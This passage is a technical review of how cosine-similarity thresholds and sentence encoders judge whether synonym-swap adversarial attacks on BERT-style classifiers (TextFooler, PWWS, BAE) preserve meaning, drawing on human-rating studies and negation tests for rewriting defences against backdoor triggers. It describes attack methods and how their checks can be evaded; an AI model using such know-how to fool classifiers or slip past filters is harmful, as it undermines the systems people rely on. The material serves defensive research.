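Ratings of meaning alone would still not show that a comment kept its true label. Verma and colleagues kept only paraphrases that crowd workers judged grammatical and similar in meaning to the originals. They then checked the labels by hand and found 52 examples, about 4%, where the original label might no longer apply. For a toxicity classifier, raters would therefore need to judge both whether each rewritten comment means the same thing as the original and whether it is toxic.

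## The TextFooler similarity threshold and what human raters said about it

Much of the evidence on how to set a similarity threshold comes from research on attacks against text classifiers. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that swaps words for synonyms until a classifier's output changes. The attack exposes a weakness only if the altered text still deserves its original label, so TextFooler automatically checks whether the meaning is preserved, using a cosine similarity threshold. Other researchers later showed such texts to paid raters, who rejected many that the threshold had accepted.

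### What the number 0.5 meant

TextFooler considers a replacement word only if it has the same part of speech as the original and the cosine similarity between their embeddings passes a threshold. It uses word embeddings that researchers adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. It then encodes the text with and without the swap, using the Universal Sentence Encoder, and discards the swap if the two encodings are not similar enough.

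The TextFooler paper gives the word threshold as 0.7. TextAttack, a Python library that reproduces published attacks, sets it to 0.5 because, according to a comment in its code, TextFooler's released program used that value. The sentence threshold was also 0.5, but according to TextAttack's comments, the released program left out the division by π in the encoder's formula, so it subtracted the whole angle, in radians, from 1.

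| Formula for similarity | Largest angle that passes at 0.5 | Equivalent plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 60° | 0.5 |
| 1 − angle/π (the encoder's formula) | 90° | 0 |
| 1 − angle (the released code) | 28.6° | 0.878 |

The omission made the check stricter. TextAttack uses the encoder's formula and needs a threshold of 0.841 to match it. Anyone who copied 0.5 into a program that uses the correct formula or plain cosines would run a much looser test.

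The choice of text to compare matters as much as the formula. The TextAttack version looks at a window of 15 words and skips shorter texts. Skipping them probably explains an odd result in Jin and colleagues' paper. When they removed the sentence check, the average similarity between short film reviews and their altered versions fell from 0.65 to 0.58. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs for testing whether a classifier can tell if one follows from the other, it fell only from 0.45 to 0.44. They explain this by saying that the encoder is less sensitive to changes in short sentences. But the SNLI sentences average 8 words, so the program would have skipped the check for most of them. The 0.45 average is also below the threshold under all three formulas, which could not happen if every altered text had to pass a comparison with its original.

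Even longer texts did not have to pass that comparison, because TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the version just before it. Three swaps that each rotate the embedding by the permitted 28.6° could together rotate it by nearly 86°, giving a cosine of 0.07. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, measured how much this matters by attacking a version of BERT that sorts news articles by topic. TextFooler succeeded in 88.79% of attempts without any sentence check and in 84.99% with the released check. When they kept the threshold but compared every version with the original, success fell to 24.95%. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the corresponding success rates were 91.40%, 90.47% and 49.22%. The released check had little effect because it compared each version with the previous one, not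 because of its threshold or encoder.

### Two judges and a generous question

Jin and colleagues also had people judge their altered texts. They sampled 100 film reviews and 100 SNLI sentences, and two university-educated native English speakers completed each task. The judges labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered texts, and the two versions got the same label 92% of the time for the reviews and 85% for SNLI. The judges also rated each altered text as similar to its original (scored 1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average score was 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. Grammar ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.22 to 4.01 for the reviews and from 4.50 to 4.27 for SNLI.

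The label figures matter most for evaluating a classifier. The judges gave 8% of the altered reviews and 15% of the altered SNLI sentences a different label from the original. Some of these differences may be ordinary inconsistency, since the paper doesn't report how often a judge would label the same text differently on a second reading. But one of the paper's examples suggests that some reflect a real change in meaning. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a running kid in a red hat, whereas "a girl is running" doesn't, because the kid may be a boy.

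The automatic score was little help in finding such cases. The share of words that the attack changed accounted for 94% of the variation in average similarity across five classification datasets and three classifiers, and for 97% in the sentence-pair tasks. Jin and colleagues count this in the score's favour, but it also means that their average similarities add little information to the share of words changed, which can't distinguish "kid" becoming "child" from "kid" becoming "girl".

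### Asking whether the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues objected to asking raters how similar two texts are, because sentences that differ by one word look similar even if that word reverses the meaning. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, offers a ready-made similarity questionnaire with answers from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar", and they argue that it makes synonym attacks look better than they are. They instead showed raters the two texts side by side, highlighted the characters that differed, and asked how much the raters agreed that the changes "preserve the original meaning", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed that changes should count as preserving the meaning only if the average rating is at least 4, meaning "agree".

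Human raters gave ten ratings to each of 100 successful attacks for every combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". Those from GeneticAttack, an older program that also swaps synonyms, averaged 2.70.

On the short film reviews alone, TextFooler averaged 3.37, or 0.59 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The judges in the original study had given the same attack 0.91 on the same collection. Besides asking a different question, the original study used texts from attacks on an older type of neural network, and its two judges may have been more lenient than ten paid raters. Still, the gap is wide and in the direction that Morris and colleagues predicted.

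Better wording doesn't fully solve the problem. Hauser and colleagues also asked whether a swap preserved the meaning, and in a trial run many raters agreed that it did for pairs such as "good" and "bad". The raters were apparently judging whether both words fit the same sentence. The researchers then had to add a note and an example to explain the difference, and test pairs with obvious answers to screen out careless raters.

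### Letting raters choose the threshold

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to choose new thresholds. For words, they asked raters whether replacing one word with another would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence, grouped the answers by cosine similarity, and chose 0.9. Using that word threshold, they produced altered texts at sentence thresholds of 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. They collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples per threshold, and at 0.98 the raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. At the six cents they paid per rating, those 5,000 ratings would cost $300, which makes this step inexpensive.

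The new threshold differs from the old one in more than strictness. It applies to the plain cosine from a BERT-based encoder trained by the Sentence-BERT method, whereas TextFooler used the Universal Sentence Encoder. Morris and colleagues also sensibly added a grammar checker, since strict thresholds tend to favour ungrammatical inflections. They then attacked BERT classifiers again.

| Texts | Rating before | Rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
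|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The Yelp texts score just below the required 4. Even when the average is slightly above 4, many individual texts could score below it. The raters also often disagreed. At the 0.98 threshold, an average of 5.6 out of ten chose the most common answer.

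A random sample of ten attacks on short film reviews illustrates what the stricter checks removed. In one, TextFooler changed "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", while the adjusted version used "clever traits". In another, TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", and the classifier's prediction went from negative to positive. A human reader might well have judged the altered review positive too. The adjusted version found no acceptable attack on that review.

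To see which check was responsible for the improvement, Morris and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured attack success.

| Check removed | IMDB | Yelp | Short film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Grammar | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Sentence threshold (0.98) | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| Word threshold (0.9) | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The word threshold accounted for most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even though every text still had to reach a sentence cosine of 0.98. IMDB reviews average 215 words, and a few bad swaps barely change the embedding of a text that long. Yelp reviews average 152 words and the short film reviews 20, and among the reviews the sentence threshold alone restricted the attack less when the texts were longer.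 The sentence-pair collections don't fit this pattern. Their texts average only 8 to 12 words, but success without the word threshold was 69.8% on SNLI and 82.7% on a similar collection, perhaps because changing one word so easily alters whether one sentence follows from another.

### Swapped words in and out of context

Two words can look like synonyms on their own but not in a sentence. Hauser and colleagues tested this for four attacks. For each attack, raters judged 100 word swaps as isolated pairs and another 100 within an 11-word excerpt. They rated whether the meaning was preserved on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 means "somewhat agree".

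| Attack | Source of the new words | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | nearest word embeddings | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's guesses for the position | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | BERT's guesses for the position | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, as the synonym replacement defence at Saarland University did, and applies no similarity check. Raters scored its words about as high as TextFooler's in isolation but much lower in an excerpt. Hauser and colleagues conclude that WordNet's synonyms are often related to the original word but wrong for the context, as when "deprivation" replaced the verb "want". The defence may still do better than 13%, because it picks synonyms at random. An attack keeps the swaps that push the classifier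 towards a wrong answer, and these attacks tended to pick words with low cosines.

BAE got the worst ratings of the four attacks, although its sentence check was the strictest, requiring a Universal Sentence Encoder cosine similarity of at least 0.936. It chooses replacements with BERT, which predicts words that fit the surrounding text, and an antonym often fits as well as a synonym.

Most attacks change several words, so the errors accumulate. If 24% of swaps are acceptable and swaps are independent, two swaps will both be acceptable 5.8% of the time, and three will all be acceptable 1.4% of the time. Hauser and colleagues use a similar calculation to estimate that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve the meaning. However, swaps in the same text are not really independent. The calculation also assumes that one bad word spoils a text, which is fair for a contract but harsh for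 a film review.

Hauser and colleagues' own defence shows that a classifier can stay accurate when a text loses much of its meaning. The defence makes eight copies of a text, replaces 40% of the words in each, apart from very common ones, with random words whose vectors have a cosine above 0.5 with the originals, and adds up the classifier's outputs for the copies. With a classifier trained on similarly altered texts, accuracy fell only from 94.57% to 93.84% on the news articles and from 97.31% to 96.59% on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues admit that it is debatable whether a text with 40% of its words changed is still a valid input. Raters would presumably reject many of the swaps, but the topic of the article or the opinion in the review usually remained recognizable.

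### Cosine and BLEU together in LexiMark

Researchers still use a cosine threshold to choose synonyms. In *LexiMark*, German, Antebi and colleagues (2025) mark documents by replacing uncommon words with even rarer synonyms, so that the owner can later test whether a language model trained on them. They report detection as AUROC, the chance that the test ranks a random text from the training data above a random text from outside it. They also report BLEU and the share of marked texts whose Sentence-BERT cosine with the original is above 0.8. The table shows some of their settings, with BLEU on the 0 to 100 scale.

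| How the program chose synonyms | AUROC | Texts with cosine above 0.8 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, threshold 0.8 | 94.0% | 88.33% | 60 |
| BERT, threshold 0.95 | 88.7% | 99.90% | 84 |
| Sentence-BERT, threshold 0.8 | 91.5% | 59.19% | 54 |
| Sentence-BERT, threshold 0.95 | 94.1% | 99.49% | 69 |
| "Dropout" method, top five candidates | 96.8% | 59.17% | 51 |
| "Concatenation" method, top five candidates | 95.9% | 88.57% | 53 |

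Reporting both scores makes it possible to see whether methods that change a similar amount of wording differ in cosine similarity. In the last two rows, a language model proposes the new words in two different ways. BLEU is nearly the same, so the two methods changed about as much of the wording, but far more of the concatenation texts stayed above the cosine threshold.

The 0.8 in the first column is the threshold for selecting synonym swaps, while the 0.8 in the third column's heading is a cutoff for the final text's similarity score. When Sentence-BERT was used for both selection and scoring, about 41% of the marked texts still scored at or below 0.8 with a selection threshold of 0.8. One likely reason is that the selector checks one swap at a time, while the final score reflects all of them. If so, this is the same kind of drift that weakened TextFooler's check.

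German and colleagues judged thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 too low to preserve meaning and moved to 0.95. In their example, a board "discussed" the risks of a merger. Replacing the verb with "debated" gives a cosine of 0.9 and, in their view, keeps the meaning, while "argued" gives 0.8 and implies a conflict. The example supports a threshold between 0.8 and 0.9, so it doesn't explain why 0.9 is too low. They based the choice on embedding scores and such examples rather than on human ratings.

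Human ratings would have helped German and colleagues interpret one of their results. They had found that OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the best synonyms. But when they scored the marked texts with a newer OpenAI encoder, all of GPT-4o's texts were above 0.7, 97% were above 0.8, and only 36% were above 0.9. For the BERT and Sentence-BERT selectors at 0.95, 97% to 98% of texts were above 0.9. German and colleagues suspect this is because GPT-4o replaced four or five words per sentence and the others replaced one to three. If so, GPT-4o's lower scores reflect how much it changed, and whether its sentences kept their meaning remains unknown.

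### Alternatives to a higher threshold

Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the encoder instead of raising the similarity threshold. They estimate that up to 70% of the altered texts from such attacks should be discarded because the meaning changed, and they attribute this to encoders that learn mostly from which words occur in similar contexts. Their encoder averages the embeddings from seven small classifiers trained on labelled data, such as positive and negative reviews, so that "so good" and "so bad" are far apart. They counted an attack as successful only if human raters also judged that the meaning had survived. By that count, attacks using their encoder succeeded 1.2 to 5.1 times as often as attacks using existing ones. An encoder built from classifiers may measure something closer to the label than to the full meaning,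 which could work well for a defence.

Another option is to restrict the kinds of words a program may change. In *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) showed raters 1,800 customer reviews next to TextFooler's versions and asked how close each pair was, from 1 (very close) to 5 (very different). The average rating was 2.82, but it was 3.12 when TextFooler had altered a name, such as by changing the country China to "porcelain". Names were the only one of three suspect categories with a statistically significant effect, and the three together explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

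Tonni and colleagues then blocked mismatched inflections, foreign words and changes to names, and reran the attack on the 449 worst-rated texts. Ratings improved for 247 of them, and the overall average fell to 2.54. That average overstates the improvement, because they kept a new version only where its rating was better, so the average could only improve. Most of the 449 also probably had only one rating, and texts picked for bad ratings tend to be rated better the second time even if nothing has changed. The rules still look worthwhile, since they catch errors such as "porcelain" that a cosine threshold let through.

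Looking natural is separate from preserving meaning. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, by Tonni, Faustini and Dras, asked raters to read single film reviews and score, again from 1 to 5, how sure they were that a computer had altered them. Original reviews averaged 2.05 and TextFooler's versions 2.24, a difference that just missed statistical significance. But when raters compared pairs from the same collection side by side, TextFooler's versions averaged 2.94 for closeness to the original, the middle of the scale. A fluent rewrite can therefore differ from its original in ways that a reader who sees only the rewrite may not notice. BLEU did not predict suspicion either, with a correlation of −0.057.

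### Where a calibrated threshold applies

The 0.98 threshold that raters chose applies to one encoder. Herel and colleagues set a threshold of 0.95 for theirs, after testing on pairs that Morris and colleagues had collected ratings for, and describe the two values as similar. But a cosine of 0.95 allows an angle of 18.2°, compared with 11.5° for 0.98, and the range of similarities between sentences varies widely from one encoder to another, so the closeness of the two thresholds means little.

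The human ratings behind the 0.98 threshold also cover only synonym replacement. The raters saw texts with a few swapped words, each of which had already passed the word threshold, which did most of the filtering. Back-translation can reorder a sentence or replace a phrase with a single word, so there may be no word pairs to check. No human ratings support using 0.98 for back-translated texts, and the IMDB result suggests that it would allow serious changes in long texts.

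The threshold may be too strict for random synonym replacement. The raters judged texts that an attack had selected for fooling a classifier, and these probably preserve meaning less well than random swaps with the same cosine similarity. Hauser and colleagues similarly argue that thresholds of 0.9 and 0.98 discard many swaps that raters would accept.

A defender would struggle to use such a strict threshold anyway. On the short film reviews, it cut the share of words TextFooler changed from 18.9% to 11.1%. An attack that finds no acceptable swap fails, but a defence still has to give the classifier some text. If it falls back on the original, the trigger remains.

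A defender could still reuse the calibration procedure by having people rate rewrites at several thresholds for both meaning and label. The resulting threshold would apply only to that rewriting method, that encoder and texts of about that length.

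## Synonyms, antonyms and random words: controlled tests of sentence encoders

Human ratings can show that a similarity threshold accepted bad texts, but they rarely show why, because an attacked text usually contains several changes at once. A controlled test makes one known kind of change, such as replacing words with their antonyms, and measures how the score changes. Chiang and Lee (2022) ran such a test on the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses for its sentence check, in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* They also looked at where the replacement words come from.

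### Synonyms of the wrong sense

WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In the film review "I highly recommend it", the verb means expressing a good opinion, and the only synonym listed for that sense is "commend". "Recommend" can also mean pushing for something, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home, and the synonyms for that sense are "urge" and "advocate". A program that ignores senses will treat all three words as synonyms of "recommend" and may produce "I highly urge it".

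Chiang and Lee counted how often PWWS, an attack that takes its replacement words from WordNet, picks a word that belongs to the wrong sense of the original. They used 4,140 short news items from AG News in which PWWS had changed which of four topics a BERT classifier predicted. A program guessed the sense of each original word from its context and checked whether the replacement belonged to that sense. Of the 26,600 replacements, 20.2% matched the sense, 75.4% belonged to a different one, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word, such as another tense. An appendix that adds a category for unrelated words gives slightly lower shares for matching and different senses, 16.2% and 73.2%.

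This count may be too harsh, since WordNet divides meanings finely and a program that guesses senses makes mistakes. But Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted only 13% of PWWS's swaps in context, so most of the swaps are bad by two very different measures. Part-of-speech tags like those in the Saarland study could not have prevented this kind of error, because "recommend" is a verb in both senses.

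Chiang and Lee also examined three other sources of replacement words. For each word that TextFooler had changed, they collected the top 30 candidates from each source and sorted them by type.

| Source of 30 candidates | Right-sense synonyms | Wrong-sense synonyms | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest word embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
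| BERT, with the word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, with the word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

The Saarland study's word filling method works like the middle row, where fewer than one candidate in 300 is a right-sense synonym. Chiang and Lee treat "everything else" as mostly invalid, which is probably too strict. For example, WordNet doesn't list "great" as a synonym of "good". By their count, 90.9% of the swaps TextFooler made against a BERT news classifier fall into this category, yet Hauser and colleagues' raters accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps in context. The texts differed, but some of the "everything else" words are presumably fine.

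### Replacing up to ten words

For their main experiment, Chiang and Lee took AG News items that TextFooler had attacked and noted which words it had changed, about 9 out of 38.6 on average. They then replaced those same words in the original text with their own substitutes, one at a time up to ten, each time using only one kind: right-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms, antonyms, other forms of the original word, random common words or random rare words. After each replacement they computed the similarity to the original text, using a window of 15 words around the latest change.

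The average similarity for antonyms stayed close to the average for synonyms, although an encoder that measured meaning would score right-sense synonyms well above both antonyms and random words. The two kinds of synonym scored about the same, and other forms of the original word scored highest. Even after ten replacements with random common words, the similarity was still roughly 0.80 or more.

Chiang and Lee list sentence-similarity thresholds of 0.878 for TextFooler and 0.936 for BAE, but only 0.7 for the CLARE attack and at most 0.7 for BERT-Attack. A threshold of 0.7 would accept a typical news item with random words in it. The higher thresholds would reject more of these texts but also many valid ones, because the scores for the different kinds of replacement overlap so heavily that no single threshold separates the right-sense synonyms from the rest.

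In a text of 38.6 words, a 15-word window around the tenth replacement contains only about four of the ten replacements. But when Chiang and Lee compared whole texts, which included all ten, the similarities were even higher, apparently because the unchanged words outside the window raised the score more than the extra replacements lowered it.

The newer encoders all-MiniLM-L12-v2 and all-mpnet-base-v2, each trained on about a billion sentence pairs, did not solve the problem and behaved much like the Universal Sentence Encoder. Two smaller encoders trained only on sentence pairs with human similarity ratings were better at separating antonyms from synonyms, although the site that hosts one of them marks it as deprecated because its embeddings are poor.

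### Why strict thresholds favour inflected forms

TextFooler also checks each pair of words, using embeddings adjusted to push antonyms apart. Chiang and Lee tested how well this check separates right-sense synonyms from one other kind of word at a time. At any threshold, precision is the share of accepted words that are right-sense synonyms, and recall is the share of right-sense synonyms that are accepted. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The area under the curve of precision against recall is 1 for a perfect check.

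| Right-sense synonyms against | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

Chiang and Lee give 0.5 as the score for guessing, which is correct only if the two kinds of word are equally common. They don't report the proportions, so 0.627 and 0.433 are hard to interpret exactly, though their order is still informative. The word check is very good at rejecting antonyms, which the sentence encoder misses. This may partly explain why tightening the word threshold had most of the effect in Morris and colleagues' tests.

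"Market" and "marketed" have closer embeddings than most pairs of synonyms, so raising the embedding threshold removes synonyms, including those with the right sense, before it removes "marketed". The sentence encoder also scores other forms of the same word higher than synonyms, so raising both thresholds makes the problem worse.

Chiang and Lee found this pattern in the output of the tightened TextFooler. It changed "world oil market" to "world oil marketed" and, in a news item about Venezuela, "recall vote" to "recall voted". To test LanguageTool, the grammar checker that Morris and colleagues had added, Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per item. That may be why removing the grammar check made so little difference in Morris and colleagues' tests.

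The tightened thresholds may have received good ratings partly because they excluded most real synonyms. Raters may well agree, correctly, that changing "market" to "marketed" preserves meaning, but those ratings provide little evidence about whether a cosine of 0.98 is safe for the synonyms that a defence would use.

Inflected forms may also protect less well against backdoors like the one that responded to "truthful" almost as reliably as to "honest".

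### HEROS: one change per sentence

Chiang and Lee looked up synonyms and antonyms automatically, so some of the replacements didn't fit their sentences. For *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023), Chiang, Chuang and colleagues chose the words by hand. They took 1,000 sentences from Reddit comments, such as "And that is why it is (or was) illegal," and spent 72 hours with four online dictionaries finding a synonym and an antonym for one verb or adjective in each. They required each synonym to match the word's sense in context and adjusted neighbouring words where necessary. The resulting dataset, HEROS, contains six altered versions of every sentence.

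| Version | Change to the example |
|---|---|
| Synonym | "illegal" becomes "illegitimate" |
| Antonym | "illegal" becomes "legal" |
| Other word | "illegal" becomes "here", a word BERT predicted for that position |
| Typo | "illegal" becomes "illiegal" |
| Main verb negated | "that is why" becomes "that is not why" |
| Replaced word negated | "illegal" becomes "not illegal" |

HEROS does not include correct similarity scores, because Chiang and colleagues think the right score depends on the task. A search engine may reasonably score a sentence and its denial as similar, since they concern the same subject. The dataset only shows which changes lower an encoder's similarity score a lot and which lower it a little. A rewriting defence needs an encoder that gives high scores to the synonym and the typo and low scores to the antonym and both negations.

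### Subtracting the similarity of random pairs

Chiang and colleagues tested 60 encoders and needed to compare their scores. Raw cosines are unsuitable because unrelated sentences score much higher with some encoders than with others. To correct for this, they split the 1,000 original sentences into two halves and paired every sentence in one half with every sentence in the other. The average cosine of these 250,000 pairs is the encoder's baseline. They then rescaled each score:

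normalised cosine = (cosine − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

With this correction, a pair no more similar than two random sentences scores 0, and identical sentences score 1. Parupudi's averages for random pairs come from different sentences, but they show how much the correction can matter.

| Encoder | Baseline | Normalised score of a raw 0.8 | Raw cosine needed for a normalised 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
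| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.796 | 0.804 |
| Plain BERT | 0.549 | 0.557 | 0.910 |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.342 | 0.939 |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | −49 | 0.999 |

The correction barely changes scores from all-MiniLM-L6, but it lowers a score of 0.8 from E5-large to 0.34. Encoders built from large language models may need it too. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) compared about 6.4 billion pairs of words and found that random pairs scored higher with OpenELM, the LLaMA models and OpenAI's ada-002 than with older encoders.

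Normalisation subtracts and divides by the same numbers for every pair of texts, so it can't change the order in which an encoder ranks them. If an encoder scores antonyms above synonyms, it will still do so after normalisation. The baseline also depends on the texts, because random comments from a car forum will resemble each other more than random comments from all of Reddit. A defender would have to calculate the baseline from the classifier's own inputs.

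### Training data decide what counts as similar

The 60 encoders differed widely on HEROS, and Chiang and colleagues trace most of the differences to the training data. Encoders trained only on question-answer pairs were insensitive to negation. This makes sense, because "yes, it is legal" and "no, it is not legal" are both good answers to the same question.

Encoders trained on paraphrases were highly sensitive to negation and antonyms. Their training data included inference pairs like those Reimers and Gurevych used, some of them contradictory. Training pushes the embeddings of contradictory sentences apart, and a negated sentence is a typical contradiction. The one exception was a very small encoder, which perhaps had too few parameters to learn the distinction.

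Most of the encoders trained on all available data scored negated sentences even higher than sentences with a synonym. They had learned from 1.17 billion pairs in 32 datasets, but only 0.24% of these were inference pairs. That is still about 2.8 million pairs, more than Reimers and Gurevych used, so the share seems to matter more than the absolute number. all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which Nakajima and Mizuno used to compare scientific abstracts with their rewrites, is one of the encoders trained on all available data.

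Encoders trained without labelled pairs were also mostly insensitive to negation. One of them was DiffCSE, which Chiang and Lee had suggested a year earlier as a better check for synonym attacks. Further training such encoders on inference pairs sharply lowered the similarity scores for negations and antonyms and raised those for synonyms. Because the starting encoder was the same, this is the best evidence that the training data cause the difference.

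These results make some earlier scores harder to interpret. For example, Sagar and colleagues don't name their encoder, and some models from the Sentence-BERT developers are sensitive to negation while others aren't. Their average cosine above 0.8 could therefore mean that few comments had their meaning reversed, or that the encoder couldn't detect the reversals.

On HEROS, encoders trained on question-answer pairs gave sentences with a typo lower similarity scores than sentences with a synonym, although people read past typos easily. Among encoders based on Google's T5 language model, larger versions handled typos better. In the Saarland study, character deletion had the lowest cosine similarity of the five methods. That may reflect the encoder's trouble with misspelled words more than any loss of meaning.

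*Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) says that the similarity a model learns depends entirely on what its developers trained it to do. HEROS supports a slightly weaker claim, since model size also made some difference.

### Why the standard benchmarks missed this

Researchers usually choose encoders by their scores on benchmarks like those Reimers and Gurevych used, which compare cosine similarities with human ratings of sentence pairs. Chiang and colleagues measured word overlap between the paired sentences using ROUGE-1, which combines the fraction of each sentence's words that also appear in the other.

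| Dataset | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 (two-word sequences) |
|---|---|---|
| STS-b | 55.8 | 32.5 |
| SICK-R | 61.2 | 37.4 |
| HEROS | 92.9 | 84.8 |

Changing one word in a 14-word sentence gives a ROUGE-1 of 92.9. Most sentence pairs in the two standard benchmarks have far fewer words in common. An encoder can do well on these pairs by recognizing shared topics and vocabulary, since sentences that share more of these also tend to be closer in meaning. The benchmarks rarely include pairs with almost identical wording and opposite meanings. Rewriting defences risk producing such pairs because they keep most of the original words.

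Chiang and colleagues found two encoders with almost the same benchmark average, 81.07 and 81.12. The first, a large model trained on all available data, gave negated sentences very high similarity scores, while the second, a smaller model trained on paraphrases, did not. Someone choosing by benchmark score would have no reason to prefer either.

The STS-b rating scale contributes to the problem. It runs from 0, for texts about different topics, to 1, for completely equivalent texts. Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that no point on the scale mentions negation. A rater could reasonably place "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" near the middle.

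### Negation in newer encoders

Cao tested eight newer general-purpose encoders from the GTE, BGE, E5 and mxbai families. The opening example compares two variants of the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a paraphrase that people rated 0.96 for similarity and a simple negation. Of the nine encoders used in this example, eight gave the negation a higher cosine similarity to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95. With bge-base, the paraphrase scored 0.88 and the negation 0.96.

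Cao then repeated the comparison on the whole STS-b training set, using a program to negate the first sentence of each pair. The cosine between a sentence and its negation was always between 0.6 and 1. Cao grouped the pairs by human rating and counted how often an encoder scored the negation above the sentence's partner. The negation scored higher 99.27% of the time when the partner was rated up to 0.2, meaning unrelated or nearly so, and 51.57% of the time when the partner was rated 0.6 to 0.8. For the closest partners, the paraphrase scored higher in 77.25% of cases. On average, then, these encoders treat a sentence's negation as roughly equivalent to the sentence, with some details changed.

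Length doesn't explain all of this. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), a study of medical reports, compared "Evidence of tumour" with "No evidence of tumour" and got cosines of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96 from three encoders. The phrases have only three and four words, so there is little unchanged text to dilute the change. The encoder that gave 0.87 gave only 0.56 to "History of diabetes" and its negation, so the effect of negation can vary between phrases even within one encoder.

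*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri, 2026) compares inserting "not" at random places in a sentence with inserting "a" or "the", so that both changes add one word. An encoder that responds to meaning should change the sentence's embedding more for "not". One Dutch encoder did so on short descriptions of job skills, with only about 2% overlap between the two sets of scores. FastText, an older method, changed the embedding more for the articles. Most of the skill descriptions have fewer than ten tokens, which probably makes this an easy test.

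The most worrying results for back-translation come from Mahajan and colleagues. They had a language model write sentences built around 1,200 words and alter them in various ways, then measured the average angle between the embeddings of the original and altered sentences.

| Encoder | Synonym | Antonym | Negation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 18.1° | 27.2° | 38.5° | 42.6° |
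| SimCSE | 9.4° | 21.0° | 26.8° | 26.2° |
| LLaMA 3 | 12.4° | 17.0° | 21.8° | 27.2° |
| OpenELM | 8.6° | 9.9° | 13.0° | 20.1° |

In all seven models tested, including three not shown here, antonyms were closer to the original than paraphrases were. With Sentence-BERT, a cosine threshold of 0.8 would accept the typical antonym, at about 0.89, and reject the typical paraphrase, at about 0.74. These paraphrases were free rewordings, and back-translation usually changes less, so its scores should be higher. Still, a threshold low enough to accept free rewordings will also accept many antonyms.

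The latest test gives more encouraging results for negation. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extends a method from *Sentence Smith* (2025) that converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, makes one edit and turns the graph back into text. The edits negate a statement, swap who did what to whom, replace a word with its antonym, or replace a word with a more general one, such as "penguin" with "bird". An encoder then has to decide whether the original or the edited English sentence is closer to a translation of the original. Guessing scores 0.5.

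Across more than 275 languages, negation was consistently the easiest edit to detect, and the other three were about equally hard. LaBSE, an encoder trained to match translations, averaged 0.879. The largest Qwen3 encoder, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 0.801, and the smallest averaged 0.691. In one of the datasets, accuracy was about 16% lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, even though each edit changed only one sentence.

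The older findings are still relevant. ALEE tests whether an encoder can tell which of two sentences is closer to a third, but a defender has only one rewrite and needs to know whether it is close enough. An encoder could rank every pair correctly while giving the original 0.97 and its denial 0.95, and a threshold of 0.8 would accept both. Michail and colleagues note that their measure doesn't assess absolute scores.

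### Corrections and what they cost

Cao proposes a correction that leaves the encoder unchanged. A cosine is a sum with one term for each number in the embedding, so some positions in the list contribute more than others to telling a paraphrase from a negation. Given example sentences with a paraphrase and a negation of each, Cao computes how much position k adds, on average, to the paraphrase's cosine beyond what it adds to the negation's. Call this vₖ, rescaled so that the largest is 1. The weight for each position is then

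wₖ = e^(a·vₖ) / (e^(a·v₁) + … + e^(a·v_D))

where D is the length of the embedding and a controls the strength of the correction. With a = 0 all weights are equal, which leaves the cosine unchanged. Larger values emphasize the positions that react to negation.

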